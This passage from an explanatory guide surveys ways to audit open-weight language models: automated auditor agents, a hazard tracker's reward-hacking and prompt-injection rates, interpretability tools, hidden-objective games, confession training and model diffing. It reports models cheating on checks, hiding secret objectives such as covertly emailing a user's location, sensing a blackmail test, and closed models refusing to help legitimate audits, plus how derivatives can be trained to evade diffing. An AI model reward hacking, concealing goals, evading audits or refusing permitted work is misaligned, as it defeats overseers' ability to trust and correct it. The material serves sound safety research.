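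Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten model organisms, which are models they had instructed to have a particular quirk. Bloom clearly separated nine of them from the same models without the instruction. The exception was self-promotion, and the records showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand to compare with the AI judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, while gpt-oss-120b looked less suitable as a judge. Bloom is a poor choice for behaviours that depend on a checkable fact, such as whether the target's code works, because the judge may not be able to tell.

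### Open and closed models in the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Because Petri and Bloom write new conversations for every target, no two models face exactly the same test. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, took a more traditional approach with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched in December 2026. The tracker compares leading models on 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with Nvidia.

One benchmark measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, according to iAfrica. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* notes that two closed models, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, did worse than the open ones. Gray Swan attributes the cheating to training, where models often learn to cheat because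 they are rewarded for passing a check. That would apply to open and closed models alike. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because an agent has many opportunities to cheat each day.

The gap between open and closed models is clearer for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Within 15 attacks, Gray Swan compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of these rates are high partly because the models were attacked repeatedly. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% would correspond to about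 17% per attack, and 64.7% to about 7%. Real attacks aren't independent, but an attacker can usually try more than once.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia took part in designing the tests, but this doesn't seem to have helped its own model much. A more important limitation is that the tracker covers only official releases. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that a company hosting an open-weight model wants to know that it is reasonably aligned by default. The tracker can help with that, but a company that downloads somebody's fine-tune of Kimi would need to run the tests again.

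### Choosing the auditor model

The most capable models may refuse to help with an audit. Slater and colleagues wanted GPT-5.6 Sol to test whether targets would follow harmful instructions, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked many of the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. They had also planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with three open-weight models, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. Hugging Face also turned to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, when closed models blocked its investigation of the July 2026 break-in, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block users who generate too many harmful requests.

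The choice of auditor can greatly change the result. In Slater and colleagues' audits without extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 1.7 for reward hacking with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and 3.9 with Grok 4.5. Its sycophancy scores were 5.7 and 7.4, respectively. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect in a model they had instructed to grow more and more cheerful. It scored about 6 points above the ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only 1 point above when GPT-5 did. Slater and colleagues suggest piloting a study with several auditors.

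The strongest auditor available is the best choice for finding the worst a model will do, but comparing two derivatives may require a weaker one. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) audited open-weight Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, each in a normal and an abliterated version, on eight Norwegian scenarios. The researchers used Petri and a simpler tool of their own, SimpleAudit, and both separated the two versions well. On Petri's general "concerning" dimension, a random abliterated run scored worse than a random normal run more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers made GPT-5 the auditor in SimpleAudit, even the normal models scored so low that the differences between them disappeared.

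Abliteration is also easy to detect. Most derivatives differ less dramatically from their parents, and Petri may miss these differences. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared a base model with versions fine-tuned on differently filtered data, using 1,500 audits for each filtering method. The average "concerning" score was 2.82 for the base model and between 2.91 and 3.04 for the fine-tuned versions, although multiple-choice questions did detect differences. The researchers suspect that a short conversation rarely puts enough sustained pressure on a model to bring out what it learned in fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

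### Seeds, repetitions and settings

An audit can find only the behaviour that its seeds lead to. In 2025 Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying ones people had written. Even a large library of seeds may suit a particular audit badly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment, kept only 101 of Petri's 173 seeds and 8 of its 38 dimensions, because others measured things such as how funny the target was. An auditor of an open-weight model should probably write extra seeds for the tasks people download it to do, and in the languages they use.

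The results also depend on what other information the auditor agent has. Slater and colleagues gave it records of the target's behaviour on a reward-hacking benchmark and the benchmark's abstract. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 1.7 to 4.8. Across the models they tested, the abstract alone produced most of the increase, and the increase disappeared with a differently worded description of reward hacking. Two honest auditors could therefore test the same file for the same behaviour and publish very different numbers.

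Running each seed several times makes rare behaviours easier to catch. Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of the conversations that give it a reason to, and ten seeds give it a reason. Running each seed once gives about a 10% chance of seeing any deception, and running each ten times gives about 63%. Repetition also makes average scores more stable. For the normal models in Gautam and colleagues' study, the score from a single run typically differed from the score over ten runs by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, but it was bound to be small because the nine runs were drawn from the same ten.

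The settings are harder to choose for an open-weight model than for a closed one because there is no single official service to imitate. People can run an open-weight model in any program, with any system prompt or none, but Dish supports only three coding programs, all from developers of closed models. A reasonable compromise is to run the full set of seeds in the setup the developer recommends and a smaller set in several others. The amount of reasoning should also vary. Anthropic turned reasoning off for its own and OpenAI's models in the version 2.0 tests to get more diverse behaviour, and Gupta and colleagues found that more reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 less biased towards itself.

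Petri can also write the first words of the target's reply. Meridian Labs leaves this off by default because many closed models no longer support it. An audit of an open-weight model should include it but report those results separately, since the target didn't generate the first words itself.

### What judges miss

Judge models are sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient. Anthropic noticed that they sometimes marked a conversation as misaligned when it plainly wasn't under the scoring rules, apparently because something else in it seemed worth flagging. Adding extra scoring dimensions, such as "disappointing behaviour", sometimes helped. GPT-5 was more lenient than other judges towards OpenAI's models. Small judges overlook serious failures. In Gautam and colleagues' study, a judge with 4 billion parameters gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as severe.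 The figure was about 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, and 4% when GPT-5 judged the same cases again.

A broken audit can also look like a good result. In one of Slater and colleagues' runs, Grok 4.5 wrote its commands as ordinary text, so no conversation with DeepSeek V4 Flash took place, and the record received the lowest possible score for sycophancy. Researchers who read only the high-scoring records would miss this failure, so they should also read a random sample of the low-scoring ones. Using more AI to choose which records to read doesn't remove the problem. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* used several rounds of AI agents to check the judge's selection before the researchers read the records, and it acknowledges that the agents may have thrown out real cases.

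Averaging can make even accurate scores misleading. SimpleAudit rates each conversation from 0 (a severe failure) to 4 and converts the average to a 100-point scale. A model that gets 3 in every scenario scores 75, and so does a model that gets 4 in three quarters of them and 0 in the rest. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the rate of severe failures separately. They compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, that a Norwegian public agency could run on its own computers. Borealis had a better average at all four sizes and fewer severe failures overall, but in the scenarios about language it failed severely more often at three of the four sizes.

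## Reading a model's internals with AI tools

A judge that reads only transcripts will miss anything the target keeps out of its replies. An auditor with the weights can also record the target's activations, but in a large model each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which neither a person nor an auditor agent can interpret directly. White-box tools turn these lists into something the agent can read, usually words. The agent can then use this output to decide what to ask the target next.

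Researchers often test such tools on model organisms that keep a secret the researchers already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made three kinds from open-weight models. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The User Gender model gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The Secret Side Constraint model follows instructions written in Base64, a code that makes text look like random characters, and won't reveal what they are.

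### The logit lens

A language model produces its next-token probabilities by multiplying the activation from its last layer by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies this final step to an activation from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the activation from the earlier layer, norm rescales it as the model normally would, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are a rough guess at what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Later layers may suppress some of these tokens.

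*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of Taboo models, describes a model whose secret word was "smile". The model never said the word while giving hints, but the word's probability under the logit lens peaked around layers 30 to 37. An auditor agent that receives the top tokens from layer 32 therefore has a good chance of seeing the secret word.

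The logit lens needs no training, so an auditor can use it on a new model within minutes of downloading it. But it can only return single tokens, so it might return "gold" but not "recommends gold to anyone who asks about savings". The auditor must also choose which layer and point in the text to examine. Anthropic's newer Jacobian lens looks for concepts that a model could put into words. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that some of the model's multi-step reasoning relies on these concepts.

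### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that breaks an activation down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Researchers developed it because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Its encoder converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and its decoder uses them to build an approximation ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises

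L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. If λ is too low, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activation with a jumble of features that nobody can interpret, but if λ is too high, the autoencoder discards information.

Training doesn't label the features, so another AI model usually reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a description of that feature. An auditor agent can then receive descriptions of the features that were active when the target answered.

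Some features are active almost all the time, so they are uninformative. To rank them lower, Cywiński and colleagues multiply a feature's average strength in the conversation by log(1/d), where d is how often the feature is active in general. A feature with an average strength of 3 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 28. One with an average strength of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 7, so the agent sees the rarer feature first. The agent did better when given the tokens most similar to each feature than when given written descriptions, which tended to be too broad.

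An agent shouldn't assume that a feature's label is correct. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that a feature researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection at all. Different teams also got different features from the same model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several failure modes, including duplicated features and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

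Auditors may not need sparse autoencoders for much longer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a research essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models are readable without them. A preliminary estimate for the open-weight Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this an important update but thinks some of the excitement was excessive, partly because the 90% isn't directly comparable with the much lower figures people had quoted for earlier models.

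### Steering vectors

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders show what information an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. An auditor can test this by steering, which means changing the activation and seeing how the reply changes.

To make a steering vector, the auditor runs the target on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, averages the activations for each set at the same layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had three. If the average is (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) for prompts that look like tests and (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) for ordinary ones, the steering vector v is (0.6, 0, −0.2). While the target answers, the auditor replaces each activation h at that layer with

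h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and direction. With α = −1, an activation of (0.7, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.4, 0.4), which looks less like the activations the model has during a test. If the target then starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

The agent can read the steered target's replies like any other transcript. It should also steer with a random vector of the same length, since any large enough change will disrupt the model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where simple steering did better than more complicated methods.

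Adding random noise to try to disrupt whatever makes a model keep its secret works less well. Cywiński and colleagues found that it helped only slightly, and mostly because the replies became less coherent and sometimes leaked a clue, such as a gendered emoji.

### Asking another model about the activations

With the tools above, the agent has to work out what a list of tokens or features means. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by training copies of the target model. To use one, an auditor:

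1. Runs the target on a prompt and saves its activations from one layer.
2. Writes a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder for each saved activation, followed by a question, such as "What is the assistant's goal?"
3. Adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, after the oracle's second layer.
4. Reads the oracle's answer.

Step 3 uses the formula h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, which rescales v to the length of h so that activations from different layers are all added at a suitable strength.

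The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's hidden system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a target with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on an H200 for one with 70 billion. At an assumed $4 per hour, the two runs would cost $40 and $360.

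These costs matter less for open-weight models because an auditor can reuse an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, but the oracles could still answer questions about fine-tuned versions. An auditor might therefore train one oracle for a popular parent model and use it on thousands of derivatives, though it may work less well on heavily retrained ones.

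On the secret-keeping models, the oracles did better than earlier white-box tools. They identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The researchers asked each oracle one question, whereas the earlier methods needed up to four steps tuned for the task.

An oracle's answer can be correct without revealing anything about the target's internals. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. In that case the auditor could have learned as much by reading the transcript. This is less of a problem with the secret-keeping models, because their prompts don't contain the secrets.

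A fine-tuned oracle can also fail to report particular concepts that are present in the activations, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found. If an oracle reports no sign of deception, the activations may contain none, or the oracle may be unable to describe it. An auditor who downloads an oracle from a stranger should first check that it recognises the relevant concepts in activations known to contain them.

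### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits their training to cases where researchers can work out what an activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this by training two models together. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

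‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it. Before this training, the researchers taught both models to work with short summaries of text, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense.

The finished autoencoders accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in activations. That is a lot to capture in a few paragraphs of English, but the remaining 20 to 40% could still contain a secret.

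The verbalizer and reconstructor could also have developed a private code that only looked like English. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions also contain many false details, which is a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about what the model was "thinking" in the same way. An agent should therefore treat claims about the model's thinking as leads to test by other means.

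One such test is to edit the description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The researchers have released autoencoders for several popular open models, so some auditors can use the method without training anything.

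### Getting secrets out by prompting

Cywiński and colleagues also tried methods that require control only over the text. In a prefill attack, the auditor asks for the secret, writes the start of the target's reply ("My secret is:") and lets the target finish the sentence. Another method gets the target to write the user's next message. The target may reveal the secret there, because fine-tuning may have trained it to hide the secret only when writing as the assistant. Both count as black-box methods, but often only someone who runs the model locally can use them.

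These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the User Gender and Secret Side Constraint models. White-box tools also helped, but less. When someone asks directly for a secret, the target model can refuse without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it.

Almost no method worked well on the Taboo models at first, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret word. Prefilling worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

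White-box tools were more useful when the target was answering ordinary questions and had to use its secret. In most settings, a small auditor model guessed the secret significantly more often when it received tokens or features along with the transcript. Tokens or features from the original model, before it was trained to keep the secret, generally made no difference or misled the auditor.

The experiment probably makes the tools look more useful than they would be to a real auditor. As the researchers acknowledge, each auditor model was smaller than its target and saw only one exchange, whereas a capable agent could have a long conversation with the target and might learn the secret without any tools. They also found that white-box tools were unrealistically effective in an earlier draft, because they had fine-tuned the Taboo and User Gender models on little besides the secret. They added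 ten times as much unrelated chat to make the test fair.

### The auditing game

A harder test is to find a secret without knowing what kind of secret it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Reward models are AI systems that grade a model's answers during training. The researchers made up a list of flaws in these systems, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude to exploit the flaws without admitting it.

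Four teams then looked for the objective without being told what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth could only use the model through an API and did not find it.

This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it seems, because the fourth team was only one team and lacked the training data as well as the weights. An auditor of an open-weight model usually has the weights but not the data, and none of the four teams worked under those conditions.

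In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. For example, an agent that finds that the model recommends bottled water too often may conclude that the model's goal is to promote bottled water and stop looking for a broader explanation.

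Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Combining findings helps because the agents get stuck on different hypotheses. If one agent reports bottled water and another reports chocolate, the combining agent can look for what the two have in common.

Even so, the combining agent can miss a correct answer that one of the runs found. If each run has a 13% chance of success and n runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. With more than four such runs, a pooled success rate of 42% means that the combining agent missed some correct answers. It doesn't know the objective either, and one correct report may look no more convincing than nine wrong ones. A real audit has no answer key, so the pooled rate is a better guide to what an auditor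 would achieve than the chance that at least one run succeeds.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the game. The need for training data was discouraging for auditors of open-weight models, but natural language autoencoders may let them work without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent their autoencoder and a task adapted from the same game. The agent found the cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and sometimes found it without the training data.

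Anthropic built two other agents in the 2025 study. One writes tests for a behaviour a researcher describes, much as Bloom now does. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything concerning, an approach similar to Petri's. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

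The investigator's results may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic used the Marks game to develop the agent as well as to test it. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. Researchers can measure how much a particular tool helps more easily with AI agents than with human teams. A person who has played the game knows the answer, but researchers can start a fresh agent from the same position as often as they like, with and without the tool.

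### Training a model to confess

An auditor can retrain a copy of the target to be more honest and then ask it about any hidden objective, instead of searching for one. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) did this with 770 short examples made from 385 factual questions. In each example, the model answers a question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was right. None of the examples mentions a hidden objective.

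The researchers then gave the retrained GPT-4.1 long tasks with a secret second objective. In one task, it had to plan a day trip for the user while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. It also had instructions to keep the objective confidential. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it nearly always admitted having a secret objective, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1. The ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective.

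The retrained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none. The questioning worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to more open ones. Once the model had admitted to having an objective, it tended to keep answering honestly. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when the researchers had given it an innocent objective to offer as a cover story.

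An auditor with the weights can do this without the developer's permission, and training on 770 examples costs very little. But the evidence has a serious gap, because all the hidden objectives came from the system prompt, which an auditor of a downloaded model normally writes. That auditor is more worried about objectives trained into the weights, and the experiment didn't test whether the method reveals those. Also, the confession comes from the retrained copy, so the auditor should check that the original model's behavior matches it.

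### Internal tools or more prompting?

There is a fairly strong case against devoting much of an audit to internal tools. Prefilling beat them on two of Cywiński and colleagues' three models. Activation oracles narrowed the gap, matching or beating the best black-box method on two of the three models, according to Karvonen and colleagues. But the oracles achieved only 59% on encoded instructions, far below prefilling. Black-box tools also did best in AuditBench, a larger comparison of tools for auditor agents. In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and warn that a partial or mistaken understanding of a model can create false confidence.

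Some of the field's leading teams have also changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now chooses problems where it can measure whether its methods help. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), writing that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

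However, Lindsey doesn't conclude that auditors can do without internal tools. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so transcripts may reveal less about future models. In its monitoring, Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text, but it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

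The best cases for internal tools mostly involve explaining behaviour that somebody had already noticed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Anyone reading the transcripts could see that this happened, but not why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native speaker of another language, despite the English prompts. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An auditor of an open-weight model could have formed the same hypothesis but would probably have lacked the training data to confirm it.

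Evaluation awareness is a better example of something that prompting alone may miss. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder detected such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, while the model rarely mentioned it in most of those evaluations. The autoencoder flagged only 2 of 50 real coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations.

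An agent auditing an open-weight model should probably start with long conversations, prefilling and user-turn sampling, which take little compute and no extra training. It should turn to internal tools when it finds strange behaviour it can't explain, or when the target behaves so well that it may have recognised the test. If the target is a derivative, the agent can also give an oracle the difference between the target's activations and its parent's, which may make it easier to see what fine-tuning changed.

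## Comparing a model with its parent or a rival

If an auditor knows a derivative's parent and somebody has already audited that parent, the auditor only has to explain what changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to how programmers check an update to a million-line program by reading only the 50 lines that changed. Researchers call comparing AI models in this way “model diffing.”

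Changes are harder to read in a model than in a program. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other, but fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, and nobody can interpret a list of billions of small changes. Model diffing methods therefore turn the difference into words, example texts or descriptions of behaviour that an auditor agent can investigate.

### The Activation Difference Lens

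When somebody fine-tunes a model on one narrow subject, traces of that subject often appear in the model's activations whatever text it is processing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used these traces to work out what a derivative had learned without seeing its training data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

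1. Run the parent and the derivative on the same 10,000 texts, and record both models' middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text.
2. Subtract the parent's activations from the derivative's, and average the result over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Decode the averages into words, and add them to the derivative's activations to steer its replies.
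4. Give the words and the steered replies to an auditor agent, which guesses the purpose of the fine-tuning and tests its guess by questioning both models.

Step 2 uses the formula

δⱼ = (1/N) Σ (bⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x))

where aⱼ(x) and bⱼ(x) are the parent's and the derivative's activations at position j of text x, and N is 10,000. The texts come from general web data and have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. One might be about football and another about tax, so changes that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out. The average keeps whatever fine-tuning added to the processing of every text.

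The logit lens can decode δ, but a tool called Patchscope gave better results. It inserts δ into a prompt in which the model is repeating words and records the model's next word.

One test model was a small Gemma 3 that the researchers had trained on synthetic documents containing false facts about baking, such as advice to bake cakes at 450 degrees. The decoded words included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers steered the model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cake baking method. The agent concluded that the fine-tuning was for technical culinary instruction. It had the right subject but scored only 3 out of 5, because higher scores required more of the specific false facts. An agent that reaches this conclusion still has to check whether the model's baking advice is correct.

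Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six were Taboo models, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. A GPT-5 agent with the activation data could also send five prompts to both the parent and the derivative. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had no activation data but could send 50 prompts. It identified specific details for 30%, compared with 1%. The researchers describe this as over 30 times better on details, but that ratio is very rough because the comparison agent hardly ever succeeded. Even without sending any prompts, the agent with the activation data identified the broad aim 82% of the time.

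The method also takes little compute. It uses five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 tokens per model, so an auditor could run the first two steps on every new derivative of a popular parent and use the agent only on those with suspicious words.

An auditor who can't find a model's immediate parent can still try comparing it with an earlier ancestor. Developers usually train a base model on general text first and then turn it into a chat model. For five false-fact organisms on each of two chat models, the researchers compared each organism with the base model instead of the chat model it came from. The difference then included all the chat training as well, but the agent's scores were not significantly worse.

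### Why the trace disappears

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict them slightly better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each derivative's activations that lay along δ with the parent's. The derivatives became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is overfitting.

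If that explanation is right, mixing other subjects into the training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers added varying amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer reliably identified even the subject. Some of the diluted models, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which is a drawback for whoever is doing the fine-tuning. But ordinary text is free, and a developer may mix it in for innocent reasons, such as to keep the model from losing other skills.

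Broad fine-tuning has the same effect even when no one is trying to hide anything. Chat training covers so many subjects that the method found little or no trace of it. The 91% success rate therefore applies to derivatives trained on one narrow subject with undiluted data. A derivative that produces no suspicious words may have had more varied training.

### Comparing next-token scores

A comparison of outputs can detect some diluted changes that the Activation Difference Lens misses. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that two models give to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

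Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_derivative(x) − ℓᵛ_parent(x)

where ℓ is the score, or logit. At each position in a large set of ordinary texts, a program lists the tokens whose scores rose the most, and then counts which tokens appear in these lists most often. After the words "The train leaves at", a model trained on cake documents will still probably predict a time. But if "cake" is among the most boosted tokens there and in thousands of other unrelated places, the auditor has a good clue. Looking only at what the model writes would miss it, because "cake" remains far too unlikely for the model to choose.

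Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. An auditor agent given these tokens also scored higher. In models with many planted biases, a single pass missed most of them, but it found tokens related to more than a third without the auditor having to guess what any of the biases were.

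A second version of the method groups tokens that rise together, which helps when a derivative has learned several things. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. So the method picks up the style of the training data as well as its content, and an agent could easily waste time on the style.

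Both models must use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Most derivatives keep their parent's tokenizer. The auditor also needs scores for all the tokens, which online services often don't provide.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a related method that generates text using the two models' next-token scores. In nearly all of the paper's tests, the method recovers planted facts word for word, including names and numbers. It does better than the Activation Difference Lens without using any activations. However, the model that wrote the training documents kept reusing one fictional persona, and such repetitive data may be easier to recover than more varied data.

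### Comparing the weights

An auditor can also start from the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares weights, activations and outputs on the same set of models with planted behaviours, all made from Qwen3.5-4B. The weight-based method subtracts the parent's weights from the derivative's, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and decodes them into words with a refined version of the Jacobian lens. It was the best single method, and in 11 of 12 settings its first ten words included one that named the planted behaviour.

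The researchers acknowledge that they knew which word to look for, and that a real auditor would have to recognise it in the list. They also found that somebody who expects a particular comparison can train or rearrange a derivative to defeat it, and that no single method withstood every kind of hiding they tried. An auditor should therefore compare activations or outputs as well as weights, although someone could try to evade both comparisons at once.

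Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent discoveries appeared in the controls too, so the method had detected the subject of the fine-tuning and not the planted behaviour. For example, an auditor who decodes "insulin" from a derivative learns that it was probably trained on medical text, which may already be in its model card. The auditor still has to test whether the model gives dangerous advice about insulin.

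### Asking a language model to compare replies

The simplest kind of comparison needs only the two models' replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent both models 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. A language model then:

1. listed the differences between each pair of replies;
2. grouped similar differences, with the help of a clustering program;
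3. summarised each group as a claim, such as "Model A uses more tables";
4. assigned the claim to whichever model most of the differences pointed to.

A judge model checked the claims on 500 new prompts. The researchers compared this procedure with one that ran the replies through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were more common in one model's replies. The two procedures were about equally accurate, but the language model's descriptions were more useful. For example, a simple count showed that tables went from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies in a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The language model's description mentioned the increase in tables, while the sparse autoencoder's features showed an increase in vertical bars and hyphens.

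Both procedures also detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The judge found this difference in only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but each time it identified the fine-tuned model as the harmful one. A comparison on 50 prompts would probably have produced one or two examples, which the auditor might have dismissed as noise. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned Qwen's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

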